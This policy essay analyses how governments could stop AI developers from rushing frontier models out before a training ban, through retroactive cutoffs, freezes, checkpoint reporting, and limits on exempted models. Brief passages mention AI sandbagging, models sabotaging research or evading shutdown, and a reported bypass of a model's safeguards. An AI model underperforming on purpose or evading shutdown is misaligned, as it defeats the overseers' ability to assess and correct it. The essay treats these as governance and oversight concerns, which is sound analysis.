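The US and German constitutions bar legislatures from making past training a crime. The US Constitution forbids ex post facto laws, which punish people for acts that were lawful when they committed them. In Germany the ban on retroactive criminal laws is absolute, as Wißmann (2014) notes, whereas courts weigh other retroactive laws against the public interest. Calling the punishment a civil fine may not avoid the US ban, because American courts treat a fine as criminal if it is clearly punitive.

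A law can punish someone for using a model after the ban takes effect, even if the model was trained lawfully. In 1925 the US Supreme Court ruled on a Georgia law against possessing alcohol, which was challenged by a man who had bought his supply legally before the law passed. The Court held that the law was not ex post facto, because the offence was keeping the alcohol afterwards. Similarly, the EU's deforestation regulation does not penalise a farmer for clearing land in 2021, but it bars companies from selling that farm's soya in the EU.

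A law therefore needs both a cutoff in the past and a ban on use. If it banned only training, a model trained after the cutoff but before the law took effect would stay legal, and its developer would keep the reward for rushing. Developers also need time after passage to stop using banned models before penalties begin. Extending that period doesn't restore the reward unless it lasts long enough to make a new model profitable.

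### When the date moves

Gray lost in the Supreme Court, but a month later, on 18 July 1984, Congress cancelled the charge for every employer that had left before 26 September 1980. The provision, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Title 29* (2011), also required pension plans to refund anything they had collected from those employers.

This was the second time the date had moved. The first bills had used 27 February 1979, the day the federal pension insurer sent Congress its proposal. In the Senate Finance Committee's 1980 *Open Executive Session to Consider S. 1076*, a staff member called that date controversial, and the Senate moved it to April 1980. The first change helped employers that had left early in the debate and the second helped those that left later, so in the end every employer that left before the law passed escaped the new charge. An AI company that knew this history might reasonably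 put r well below 92%.

Brazil has repeatedly moved its cutoff dates for forest clearing. In July 2006 the main soya traders agreed not to buy soya from parts of the Amazon cleared after that month. Before this agreement, the Amazon soy moratorium, nearly 30% of new soya fields in the region had replaced forest. By 2014 the share was about 1%. In 2012, however, Brazil's Congress passed a new forest code that excused many landowners from restoring forest they had cleared illegally before 22 July 2008. The code reduced the area that owners had to restore from about 50 million hectares to about 21 million. The traders later moved their cutoff to 2008 to match, so they could buy soya from land cleared in the two years after the original date.

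The rules for settlers on public land followed the same pattern. A 2009 law let people who had occupied land in the Amazon before December 2004 get title to it. In 2017, Congress moved the cutoff to July 2008. In 2019, the government tried to move it to 2014 by decree, but the decree lapsed. Anyone who occupied land after 2008 had good reason to expect another change.

It is hard to tell how much clearing these changes caused. Amazon deforestation rose after 2012, but enforcement, prices and politics also changed. The soy moratorium shows that a cutoff can work well for years while buyers honor it.

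AI developers might be able to force such a change together. If one company trained a model after the cutoff, a government could ban it with little disruption. If every leading company did, enforcing the date would take away the models most customers were using, and legislators would face great pressure to choose a later date. Each company's confidence that the cutoff would be enforced would therefore depend partly on whether it expected its rivals to respect it. Governments could weaken this effect by warning customers early that models trained after the cutoff would be banned.

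Rumours cause a different problem, because developers can act on them before any cutoff exists. Suppose they believe there is a 2% chance each month that the government will announce a ban that later passes and exempts only models finished by the day of the announcement. Finishing a frontier model a month sooner is then worth roughly 2% of the $36 billion in protected income, or $720 million. Developers wouldn't know when to schedule their last run, so they would face steady pressure to finish each model quickly instead of rushing to meet a deadline. The pressure would become much stronger if someone leaked the date.

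### A sample clause for AI

The invented ban from 2030 can serve as a test. The government announces it on 1 March, the legislature passes it on 1 June, and it takes effect on 1 December. A clause with a retroactive cutoff might read:

1. From 1 December 2030, no person may run a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, or give anyone access to one, unless it is a pre-ban model.
2. A pre-ban model is a set of parameters that its developer had saved by the end of 1 March 2030. If later training changes those parameters, the result is not a pre-ban model.
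3. If a court rules that the date in paragraph 2 cannot apply to a model, the date for that model is 1 June 2030.
4. No agency may postpone these dates or exempt a model from them.
5. Penalties apply only to acts committed on or after 1 December 2030.

Paragraph 2 exempts the exact parameters that existed on the cutoff date, so regulators need not decide whether a run had begun or finished. A developer that started a run on 28 February just to qualify would keep only a nearly random network. Developers would gain nothing by declaring a run complete, because an unfinished model would also be exempt in the state it had reached.

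As in the earlier example, the March cutoff exempts run A's model but not those from runs C and D. The clause adds a partial exemption for run B, which was under way at the announcement and due to end on 1 May. If run B began on 1 December 2029, it was about 60% complete on 1 March, and its developer may keep the model as it stood on that date but not the finished model.

Paragraph 3 limits what a developer can win in court. Without it, a judge who rejected the March date might leave 1 December as the only cutoff, which would spare run C. Under paragraph 3, run C would still fail because it ends on 15 August. Only run B could benefit from a lawsuit, and its developer has the best claim to fair treatment anyway. No clause can stop the legislature from changing the law.

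The strict wording also causes problems. Run B's developer would be left with a half-trained model that had received no post-training and might be impossible to sell. Run A's developer could not retrain its model even to fix a safety fault. A real law would probably need to allow a small amount of later training, but developers would try to use that training to make the model more capable.

The developer of run C could also lawfully use its model from August until the end of November, including to generate training data. Once the ban began, the clause would not prevent the developer from training a smaller model on that data with less than 10^25 FLOP. The smaller model would probably be worth much less than the original, so there would still be a reward for rushing, but a smaller one.

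Paragraph 2 also depends on someone being able to prove which parameters a developer had saved on 1 March. The developer holds the files and the logs, and would have months to alter them before the ban took effect.

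## Freezes and reports that start on the day of announcement

A retroactive cutoff leaves training lawful until the ban takes effect, and it relies on records that developers keep themselves. On the day it announces a ban, a government can reduce both problems by freezing large training runs while the legislature works on the law, and by ordering developers to report within days what they have already trained.

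### Stopping work while a law is made

A freeze is a temporary ban that starts at once and gives lawmakers time to write a permanent one. President Nixon used one against inflation on 15 August 1971, when he ordered American companies to hold most prices and wages steady for 90 days. Companies with advance warning could have raised their prices first, so he announced the freeze on a Sunday evening and based the ceilings on prices from the previous 30 days. Even this simple rule led to lawsuits, including *DeRieux v. Five Smiths*, in which judges had to decide whether the Atlanta Falcons football team had broken the freeze by playing games at higher ticket prices than in 1970.

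Builders may hurry to get permits when they hear that stricter zoning is coming, so city councils use freezes to stop them. In California, a council can impose a freeze immediately with a four-fifths vote. The freeze lapses after 45 days unless the council extends it, and it can't last more than two years. Courts in some other states, including Pennsylvania, let officials refuse a permit that conflicts with a zoning change the council is still considering.

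A freeze that ends too early only postpones a rush. In the invented case from 2030, the government announces a ban on 1 March that takes effect on 1 December. Suppose it also freezes large training runs for 90 days, until 30 May, and the law exempts any model finished before December. Run B, which was 60% complete, resumes and finishes at the end of July. Run C needs five months, so its developer can start on 30 May and finish at the end of October, a month before the ban. To stop run C, the freeze has to last beyond 1 July, five months before the ban. Shorter runs could still finish in time, so a freeze is safest if it lasts until the permanent ban begins.

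### Rules without notice

American agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and then wait at least 30 days before the final version takes effect. The law lets them skip these steps for "good cause", and courts have sometimes accepted that giving notice would cause the harm the rule was meant to prevent. In the early 1970s, for example, a federal agency ordered oil refiners without notice to equalise the prices they charged different groups of customers. It expected that refiners who heard about the rule beforehand would sign long-term contracts to avoid it, and a court upheld its decision in 1983.

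The D.C. Circuit was less accommodating in *Tennessee Gas Pipeline Company v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (1992). In August 1990 the commission, which regulates gas pipelines, proposed new rules for building and replacing them. It feared that companies would rush to dig before the rules were final, so it immediately required 30 days' notice of such work. Each notice needed a map and an erosion-control plan, which the commission estimated would take about four hours to prepare.

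The court agreed that the burden was light but struck down the requirement because the commission had offered almost no evidence that a rush would happen or do damage. Its only example was a company that had harmed archaeological sites while building a new pipeline, which was not evidence about replacing old ones. The judges also distinguished pipelines from oil prices, because companies can change prices quickly but plan construction well in advance and need time to complete it.

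AI training has something in common with both, because a frontier run takes months to prepare but can then be started in minutes. An agency that wanted to freeze training without notice would therefore have a reasonable case, provided it published its evidence with the rule. It could cite the stockpiling of AI chips before export controls and, ideally, developers' own training schedules. The pipeline commission's lawyer told the court that the commission had plenty of relevant experience, but the judges wouldn't count examples it had failed to cite.

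Good cause excuses an agency only from the usual procedure. The agency still needs a law that gives it power over training, and probably no current American statute does. Congress could avoid both problems by passing a short law that imposes the freeze directly, but developers could train models before the vote.

### A halt to data centre construction

U.S. Senate bill S.4214, which Bernie Sanders introduced on 25 March 2026, would freeze the construction and upgrading of AI data centres from the day of enactment, including work already under way. The bill covers any site that companies use to develop or run AI models at scale, and any site above 20 megawatts that has liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack.

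Because the halt includes work in progress, a developer would gain nothing by digging a foundation the day before enactment, the kind of token start that solar developers made to keep their tax credits. But a developer with a nearly complete site would have a strong reason to finish it before enactment, or at least to get some of its buildings running. The benefit could last a long time, because the halt would end only after Congress had passed laws on AI product approval, job losses, the sharing of AI wealth and the local effects of data centres, and had expressly lifted it.

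Companies could keep training on the chips they already had, but they might not be able to replace them, since the bill counts server racks as part of a data centre and doesn't define "upgrading". The bill also has no exception for work needed to make a half-built site safe. Also from the day of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to block exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws, to keep companies from moving their projects abroad.

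### Two models withdrawn in one evening

A US government order has already taken two frontier models offline within hours. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for cyberdefence. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, the company received an order to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to disable both models for every customer to comply. It later explained that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality.

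The order came from the Commerce Department, as a US official confirmed to Bloomberg Government, though it is often called a White House directive. It was an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that these letters take effect immediately and let the department skip the usual notice and comment. The department had often sent them to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented, since it applied to foreigners everywhere, including those living in the United States.

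The legal basis was weak. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the department relied on a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology and on a regulation about military-intelligence uses by certain countries. The regulation was an odd choice for an order covering every nationality. More seriously, a customer who sends a prompt and reads the answer never receives the model's parameters, and the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The department could argue that customers can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, but its rules generally don't treat the possibility of extracting a technology as an export. Rozenshtein, writing the day before the letter became public, considered the legal framework at least plausible on its face.

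The two sides also disagreed about the danger. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that made it identify software vulnerabilities. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the technique could produce a working cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor, and later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could also find them. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but outsiders could repeat its test, and the letter gave no details of the government's concern.

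Many of the people who lost access were trying to prevent cyberattacks. More than a hundred technology and security executives asked the government to lift the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). They argued that it had taken the best models away from defenders. CEPA, a Washington think tank, writes that the order also angered Europeans and helped Chinese competitors.

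The government first eased the controls on 26 June, letting Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a group of trusted American organisations but keeping Fable 5 off the market (Constantin, 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after a 19-day absence. By then Anthropic had trained a smaller model to screen requests, and this new classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic had also promised officials earlier access to future models.

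The order worked so quickly partly because it named one company and two products that ran on servers the company controlled. Customers could see within minutes that Anthropic had complied. A training freeze would have to reach every frontier developer at once, since stopping only one would help its rivals. Outsiders also can't see whether a training run has stopped. Export law would be an even poorer basis for a freeze than it was for the order, because a company that trains a model in an American data centre and shows it only to American staff exports nothing.

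### Reserving all compute for customers

A training freeze could leave expensive chips idle. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a stopgap that would let companies keep earning money from their chips. They could use their compute only to serve outside customers and would have to leave any unsold compute idle. The group sees this as a way to pause progress until the government has rules that allow some training again.

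The stopgap is simpler to check than a ban on certain kinds of training. An auditor with access to a company's systems wouldn't have to count the FLOP in each run or judge whether an experiment was for safety or capabilities, because all internal work would break the rule. The rule would therefore also take compute away from safety researchers. Under the group's suggested longer-term version, companies would use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research whose results they publish.

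The stopgap would leave existing models in use, so companies would still benefit from finishing one before it began, though perhaps somewhat less. A company that had been spending 60% of its compute on research could switch that compute to serving customers, which would give it two and a half times as much capacity to sell. If its rivals did the same, prices would probably fall.

The AI Futures Project names two weaknesses in the stopgap. Engineers would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently, and companies might generate training data in advance for use after the freeze. Companies would have a reason to rush because the stopgap, unlike a ban on training alone, would prevent them from generating this data later.

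Developers could generate a lot of text in a short time, because generating a token takes only about a third as many operations as training on it. In theory, a cluster that trains a model on 17 trillion tokens in 29 days could use that model to generate another 17 trillion in about ten days. In practice this would take considerably longer, because chips work less efficiently when generating text and developers discard much of the output. Still, a month's notice would be enough to build a useful stock, whereas a freeze that began on the announcement date would leave developers with only what they already had.

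A developer could try to get around the freeze by having another company generate the data as a paying customer and send it back. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes that developers agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data.

### The price of haste

Officials who act without consulting anyone often discover their mistakes afterwards. When the pipeline commission imposed its notice requirement in 1990, Tennessee Gas asked how it could list the pipes it would replace before it had tested them. It also worried that 30 days' notice would conflict with a safety regulation requiring companies to replace dangerous pipes immediately. The commission clarified both points six weeks after issuing the rule, and it granted many companies waivers. The D.C. Circuit saw these corrections as a good illustration of why agencies should ask for comments first.

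A hurried AI freeze could easily include a similar mistake. If the government had banned all training in June 2026, Anthropic couldn't have trained the classifier that helped end the dispute. Reserving all compute for customers would also have prevented that training. A freeze that applied only above a FLOP threshold would allow small fixes like this, though drafters would need to stop developers from splitting a large run into several small ones.

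A hasty order is also more likely to be challenged in court, and not only by the company that receives it. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a legal software company, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the restrictions on Anthropic's models, The Next Web (2026) reports. The government lifted them a week later. If a court suspended a training freeze, it could do more harm than if it had never allowed the freeze, because developers would know they had only until the appeal to train.

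Sudden orders may also make companies less willing to cooperate. One lawyer told Bloomberg Government that developers might stop volunteering their models for government tests if they believed the results were inaccurate and could lead to such drastic action. This would be a serious loss for a government preparing a ban, because much of what it knows about frontier models comes from their developers.

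Some legislators limit these risks by making emergency powers expire. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical agency can change the FLOP limits immediately if waiting would endanger security. The change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it. A short expiry period forces someone to review the decision, but it also gives developers a date when training might resume. A national legislature could avoid this by voting within 30 days on whether to extend the freeze until the permanent ban begins.

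### What a prompt report would record

A freeze limits what developers can do after the announcement, but the government still needs to know what they had done before it. In the invented case, a duty to report by 8 March would give the developer of run B a week, instead of nine months, to alter its records of what it had saved by the 1 March cutoff. The report should cover:

- every large training run under way or planned, with its start date, intended size and expected end;
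- the number of operations each run has used so far, with the logs that support the figure;
- a dated fingerprint of each checkpoint, or saved version of a model, that the developer may later want to use;
- the number, type and location of the chips it owns or rents.

A fingerprint here is a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that software calculates from a file. Changing a single parameter produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to create another file that matches the original. The regulator can therefore store the string without seeing the model, and later check whether the developer is using the same file. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up about 200 gigabytes, which an ordinary server can hash in minutes.

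The fingerprint proves only that a file existed when the developer submitted it. The developer of run B could train for another week and claim that its 8 March checkpoint dated from 1 March, but it would gain little, because the run would be about 64% complete instead of 60%. If the report were due after 90 days, the developer could finish the run and submit the final model as its 1 March checkpoint.

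The figures for chips and operations help inspectors catch larger lies. Ten thousand chips like those in the earlier example can complete about 3.5 × 10^23 operations a day. If a developer claims such a cluster did 10^25 operations in the 20 days before the cutoff, it is exaggerating, because the chips could have done only about 7 × 10^24. An inspector could make the same calculation to find chips whose work is missing from the report.

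Lists of planned runs would help the regulator identify runs that developers had started early to beat the ban. If run C's developer reported on 8 March that the run was due in 2031 and then started it a week later, the regulator would know that the developer had changed its plans. The developer could claim that it had always intended to start in March, but its budgets, chip orders or employees might contradict that.

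### Reporting duties so far

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 is the closest American precedent. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were training, or planned to train, models using more than 10^26 operations. The companies had to describe how they protected the models' parameters and what their safety tests had found. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and total computing power. The department proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finalised it when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

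The federal government has since relied mainly on voluntary arrangements, such as the promises Anthropic made in June 2026. State laws focus on safety incidents and model releases. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a report when they release a frontier model and to notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act requires notice of incidents within 72 hours. Neither law would give officials a list of the training runs under way on a particular day.

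The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring such reports. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has used, or will use, more than 10^25 operations in training. Since developers can estimate a run's size in advance, the notice can be due before the run ends. But the rule applies only to models intended for the European market, and it doesn't require fingerprints of checkpoints.

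The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require the most information. Before any run above 10^22 operations, a government would have to report the estimated size and give inspectors supervised access to all the code and training data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and they could ask for checkpoints during training. This would work well once the treaty was operating, but because the report is due before a run starts, the treaty would need a separate requirement to record runs already in progress when it began.

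Governments faced this problem with chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in April 1997, gave each member 30 days to declare its stocks and the factories that had made them.

| Duty | When the first report is due | Value for fixing a cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's 2023 order | About 90 days after the order | Covered current and planned runs, but late |
| California's SB 53 | When a developer releases a model | Misses unreleased models |
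| EU AI Act | Two weeks after a developer knows a run will cross the threshold | Shows large runs, but not their checkpoints |
| Draft treaty | Before a run starts | Misses runs already under way |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 30 days after entry into force | Lists existing stocks and past production |

The convention also required members to declare any chemical weapons factory they had operated since 1946, so a government couldn't avoid declaring a factory by closing it just before the deadline. An AI report could likewise cover every large training run of the past two years, including abandoned ones.

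Governments have missed deadlines and left things out of their declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Many members sent their first declarations late, and the United States did not submit its full declaration on the chemical industry until 2000. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons and ingredients after joining in 2013, then had to amend its declaration many times as inspectors found gaps. Even a false declaration can be useful, because it commits a government to a specific account that inspectors can test.

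AI developers should find it easier to meet a short deadline, since they already track their chips and save checkpoints automatically. The government could help further by requiring regular reports well before it proposed a ban. It would then have recent figures for comparison on the announcement date, without having to send a special request a month in advance, which would probably alert developers that a ban was coming.

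### When filing brings a benefit

Reports become less reliable if developers can gain an exemption by filing them. The EU discovered this when it began registering the chemicals on its market. Manufacturers and importers of existing substances had from 1 June to 1 December 2008 to pre-register them. Pre-registering let them keep selling the substances and wait until 2010, 2013 or 2018, depending mainly on the quantity, to submit full safety data. Otherwise, they had to register fully before they could continue selling.

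Pre-registration was free and required little more than the substance's name, the company's contact details and the approximate quantity. The European Chemicals Agency received about 2.75 million filings, roughly 15 times as many as it had expected. They covered more than 140,000 substances, but by the final deadline in 2018 companies had fully registered only about 21,500. Some companies had stopped selling a substance or found that an exemption applied. Many had probably filed just in case, because listing an extra substance took little effort and leaving one out could interrupt their business.

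An AI law that exempted every planned run on a list would invite the same behaviour. If listing a run cost $100,000 in staff time and the exemption could be worth $33 billion, as in the earlier example of a token start, listing it would make sense even with a 1 in 330,000 chance of using the exemption. Developers would list every run they could imagine, and the regulator couldn't tell which ones they had really planned. Arizona's rush of data centre applications suggests that developers would need only a couple of weeks to do this.

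The law can prevent this by treating reports as evidence and making exemptions depend on what existed at the cutoff. Developers would then gain nothing by listing planned runs. They would still have a reason to submit fingerprints of all their checkpoints, but this is harmless because each fingerprint must correspond to a real file and the regulator needs to store only a short string for each. To discourage omissions, the law could refuse an exemption to any model whose fingerprint wasn't submitted on time, perhaps with a brief period for correcting honest mistakes.

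Regulators would also need independent information. Chip makers know how many chips they have sold to each customer, cloud companies keep records of who rented them, and electricity use roughly indicates how heavily a data centre has been used. Inspectors can compare these records with a developer's report and interview the engineers who ran the training. S.4214 would let the Secretary of Energy issue subpoenas and carry out inspections. But the quarterly reports it requires would cover matters such as energy, water, noise and wages, not training runs.

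Penalties for false reports have to be large compared with what a developer could gain by lying. A fine of a few million dollars would hardly matter to a company protecting a model worth billions. Losing the model's exemption would be a stronger deterrent. Requiring executives to sign the report personally would give them another reason to check it. Protecting employees who expose a false report would also help, since a large training run involves too many people for a company to hide it easily from its staff.

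## Limiting what a model trained before the ban is worth

Besides penalising false reports, a legislature can reduce the value of an exemption by letting developers keep their existing models but limiting how they may use them. This discourages a rush only if a model trained just before the ban would earn less than it costs to train.

In the earlier formula, a spared model earned v dollars a month for the T months of the ban. Let f be the share of that income that the restrictions leave, and D the number of months the exemption lasts. As with a retroactive cutoff, hurrying matters only if the ban comes. A run that costs c then brings in f × v × D, so hurrying pays if:

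f × v × D > c

If income is $1 billion a month and the run costs $3 billion, f × D has to be more than three months. The table applies this condition to hypothetical restrictions during a 36-month ban.

| Restriction on the spared model | Income during the ban | Gain from hurrying |
|---|---|---|
| None | $36 billion | $33 billion |
| Cap on further training, model already finished | $36 billion | $33 billion |
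| Review at the start that half of all models pass | $18 billion on average | $15 billion |
| Exemption ends after 12 months | $12 billion | $9 billion |
| Cap on further training, model unfinished and earning a fifth as much | $7.2 billion | $4.2 billion |
| Exemption ends after three months | $3 billion | None |
| Half the income, for 12 months, with a 50% chance of passing review | $3 billion on average | None |

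A single restriction has to be severe to remove the reward. Several moderate ones can do it together, because their effects multiply.

### A cap on further training

The draft international agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP. Any further training of a model created before the agreement takes effect would count as post-training. Owners could keep running their existing models. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, and this is the only one that sets a numerical limit on post-training.

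The lower limit is a response to models that already exist. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 operations and had published the parameters of many of them. Governments can't stop people from running a model they have downloaded, but they can stop large modifications because these need many chips.

A cluster of ten thousand chips like those in the earlier example would reach the cap of 10^23 operations in about seven hours. That is enough to train a model with 100 billion parameters on roughly 170 billion more tokens, 1% of the 17 trillion in its original run. This much training could correct faults or add a speciality, but developers now use much more to make a model reason better. For example, DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the same base as its earlier V3. Scher and colleagues estimate that V3 took 3 × 10^24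 operations and R1 about 4 × 10^24, so the extra training took very roughly ten times what the cap would allow.

Without such a cap, a ban that covered only the first large training run could let developers keep improving a pre-ban model for a long time. OpenAI used one base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and got 18 months of gains from post-training alone, according to SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science*. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Kaplan likewise notes that pretraining loss doesn't measure what the later reinforcement learning adds.

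The cap would restrain some rushed models much more than others. In the invented case set in 2030, run D is 73% complete when the ban takes effect on 1 December. Under the draft's cap, its developer could add at most another 1%. A developer that had stockpiled base models to post-train later would also lose most of their value. But run C, the one its developer moved earlier because of the ban, ends on 15 August. That leaves three and a half months for post-training before the ban, so the cap would hardly affect the model.

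Developers would respond by finishing their large runs sooner. If post-training takes two months, the last large run has to end two months before the deadline, which makes it about 36% smaller at the growth rates used earlier. The resulting model would still keep nearly all its value.

The ban might even make a model trained before it more valuable. The cap would stop rivals from improving their own unfinished models, and the draft also restricts research into better training methods, so nobody could easily overtake a pre-ban model with a smaller run. Scher and colleagues think the halt might have to last for decades. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the limits in most proposals are meant to end eventually, because broad restrictions also hold back the benefits of AI. A model could still become obsolete for other reasons long before the limits end.

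The draft limits single runs but doesn't specify whether successive runs on the same model add up, and a developer could exploit this gap. Runs below 10^22 operations need no approval, so a hundred of them could add almost 10^24 operations to an old model, ten times the cap. A running total for each model would close the gap. The total should also include the operations used to generate the model's attempts during reinforcement learning, or developers could leave much of the computation out of the count.

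Even under a strict limit on total training, owners could get more out of a finished model by letting it use more computation on each answer. *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference* describes this as one of two kinds of scaling that took over when the growth of pretraining stalled. Limits on training don't cover it because it doesn't change the model's parameters.

### Barring new models from AI research

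A law could instead restrict what people use a model trained before the ban for. AI research is the use that matters most to a ban's purpose, because a model that helps invent better training methods makes any FLOP threshold less effective. The AI Futures Project suggests letting companies use a model for AI research only some time after it finished training, perhaps nine months.

The group proposed this as a way to slow AI development, not as part of a ban. While companies keep training new models, the rule holds their research tools nine months behind the frontier. The rule has little effect if AI contributes little to research, and a large effect if AI speeds up research dramatically. It also delays the point at which a model could sabotage research or pass its own goals on to its successor.

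AI models can improve a lot in nine months. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. A nine-month rule in August would have limited the company to models from November 2025 or earlier, which could presumably have led very little of that work.

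Under a training ban, the rule would only delay a model's use in AI research. A model finished on 30 November 2030, the day before the hypothetical ban takes effect, could not assist AI research until 30 August 2031. Researchers could then use it for the remaining 27 months of the 36-month ban, and it would be the best model in the world because no newer frontier models would exist. The rule would not affect sales to customers, so the $33 billion gain from hurrying would remain.

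The rule would be more useful if the law measured every model's age once, on the day the ban took effect, and barred those younger than the required age from AI research for as long as the ban lasted. In the invented case, only models finished by 1 March 2030 would qualify. That is also the announcement date, because the required age and the window both happen to be nine months. Whenever the required age is at least as long as the window, no model started after the announcement can qualify.

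Enforcing either version requires a definition of AI research. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) look for one that reasonable experts could apply and that companies couldn't escape by relabelling their work. They would rather include some harmless activities than miss important ones. They worry little about work that uses little computation, which suits their aim of limiting how much computing power companies spend on improving AI. Such work matters more for a limit on use, because a strong model might suggest a valuable idea in a single answer that takes little computation.

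The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to recognise AI research from what a model does. The project would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if companies abused them. Auditors could check for AI research inside a few large companies, but would find it much harder to check those companies' customers or anyone running a downloaded model.

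### End dates for the exemption

An end date reduces the reward more predictably, because it limits how long the owner can sell the model. The EU's AI Act, for example, exempts older general-purpose models only until August 2027.

City planners have long set end dates for buildings and businesses that break a new zoning rule. In 1954 a California court upheld a Los Angeles ordinance that gave a plumbing business five years to leave a residential district. Planners call this amortisation, because the owner has time to recover its investment. This is fair to an owner who invested before the rule existed, but applying the same principle to an AI developer that invested because a ban was coming would guarantee that its rush at least broke even.

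A legislature could avoid this by giving different models different end dates. It might let owners use models finished before the announcement for three years and those finished during the window for three months. The developer of run C would then earn about $3 billion from its $3 billion run, plus whatever it had made before the ban, while customers could move back to older models. Such a rule works like a retroactive cutoff and depends on the same evidence of when each model was finished, but it is less harsh on developers who were partway through a run.

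The time limit would work only if developers believed in the end date. In the EU, a company can keep selling an older model by bringing it into compliance. Under a ban, owners could neither make the model compliant nor replace it with a new one, so they and their customers would press for an extension. If a developer saw a 10% chance that the legislature would extend a three-month exemption to the full 36 months, it would expect 6.3 months of income. Hurrying would then gain it $3.3 billion instead of nothing.

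### Review, removal and destruction

Requiring a review before continued use makes the exemption depend on how dangerous a model is. If q is the probability that a model passes, its expected income during the ban is q × v × T. With the usual figures, a developer would rush unless it thought its model had less than a one in twelve chance of passing. An ordinary safety review that most models pass would therefore do little to prevent a rush, though it could encourage developers to test their models more carefully.

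The summary by Sanders and Casar puts more weight on a model's capabilities than on its age. Their proposed agency would oversee the destruction of superintelligence. It would also check frontier systems at every stage for dangerous capabilities, such as evading shutdown commands or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, so that these can be removed. Violators would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the summary calls the "corporate death penalty".

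Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a developer that rushes gains more from a more capable model, but under the Sanders–Casar approach this is true only up to the point where the agency would order the developer to weaken or destroy the model. A developer would therefore aim for a model just below that point, or try to make a stronger one look weaker. The AI Futures Project expects that auditors could often detect deliberate underperformance by training the model on the tasks in question and checking how much it improves.

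Reviewers would still have to measure capabilities accurately. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Removing a dangerous capability usually takes further training, which a strict cap might prevent. The draft agreement would let its technical body grant exceptions for activities it considers safe, so the two approaches could be used together.

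### If a spared model is already dangerous

All these options assume that people can safely keep using the models a ban exempts. *The Closing Window* (Peter Barnett, 2026) examines what happens if they can't. Barnett, who also co-wrote the draft agreement, calls a model catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe, substantially help create a model that could, or do either after modification. Once such a model exists, governments have to control inference as well as training.

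That is much harder because a developer might need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a model but only a few to run it. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably find data centres with about 10,000 or more of Nvidia's H100 chips but may miss smaller ones. The draft agreement would let people keep up to 16 H100s unmonitored. Together, 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the largest open models, which take up about 1,000 gigabytes.

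Governments would then have to watch even small clusters, either to detect forbidden work or to confirm that they ran only approved models. Destroying the dangerous model might not be enough, because developers make many copies of a model during training, on many chips, and Barnett considers verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. An American agency could supervise the destruction that Sanders and Casar propose, and could punish anyone who kept a copy, but it would struggle to convince China that no copies remained.

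Scher and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough that running them would do much to advance superintelligence. Kinniment and colleagues' findings from November 2026 make that a weaker basis for broadly exempting existing models. A rush would weaken it further, because it would add the most capable models just before the ban began. A government that expected a rush would therefore need to plan to monitor inference from the ban's first day, even if it meant to regulate only training.

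### The case against restrictions

Much of the harm from a common end date would fall on customers, because businesses build products around particular models. The sudden withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026 took tools away from people defending computer networks, and a common end date could withdraw every frontier model at once. Barnett would ideally let people keep using existing models that aren't dangerous, because this makes a halt less costly and easier to defend politically.

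Restrictions could also reduce industry support for a ban. A company with a leading model has much less reason to accept a ban if the exemption is worth only a few billion dollars. Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint in any case, and he expects their influence to grow. Applying the harshest restrictions only to models finished after the announcement would at least spare companies that had not rushed and leave their customers with models to use.

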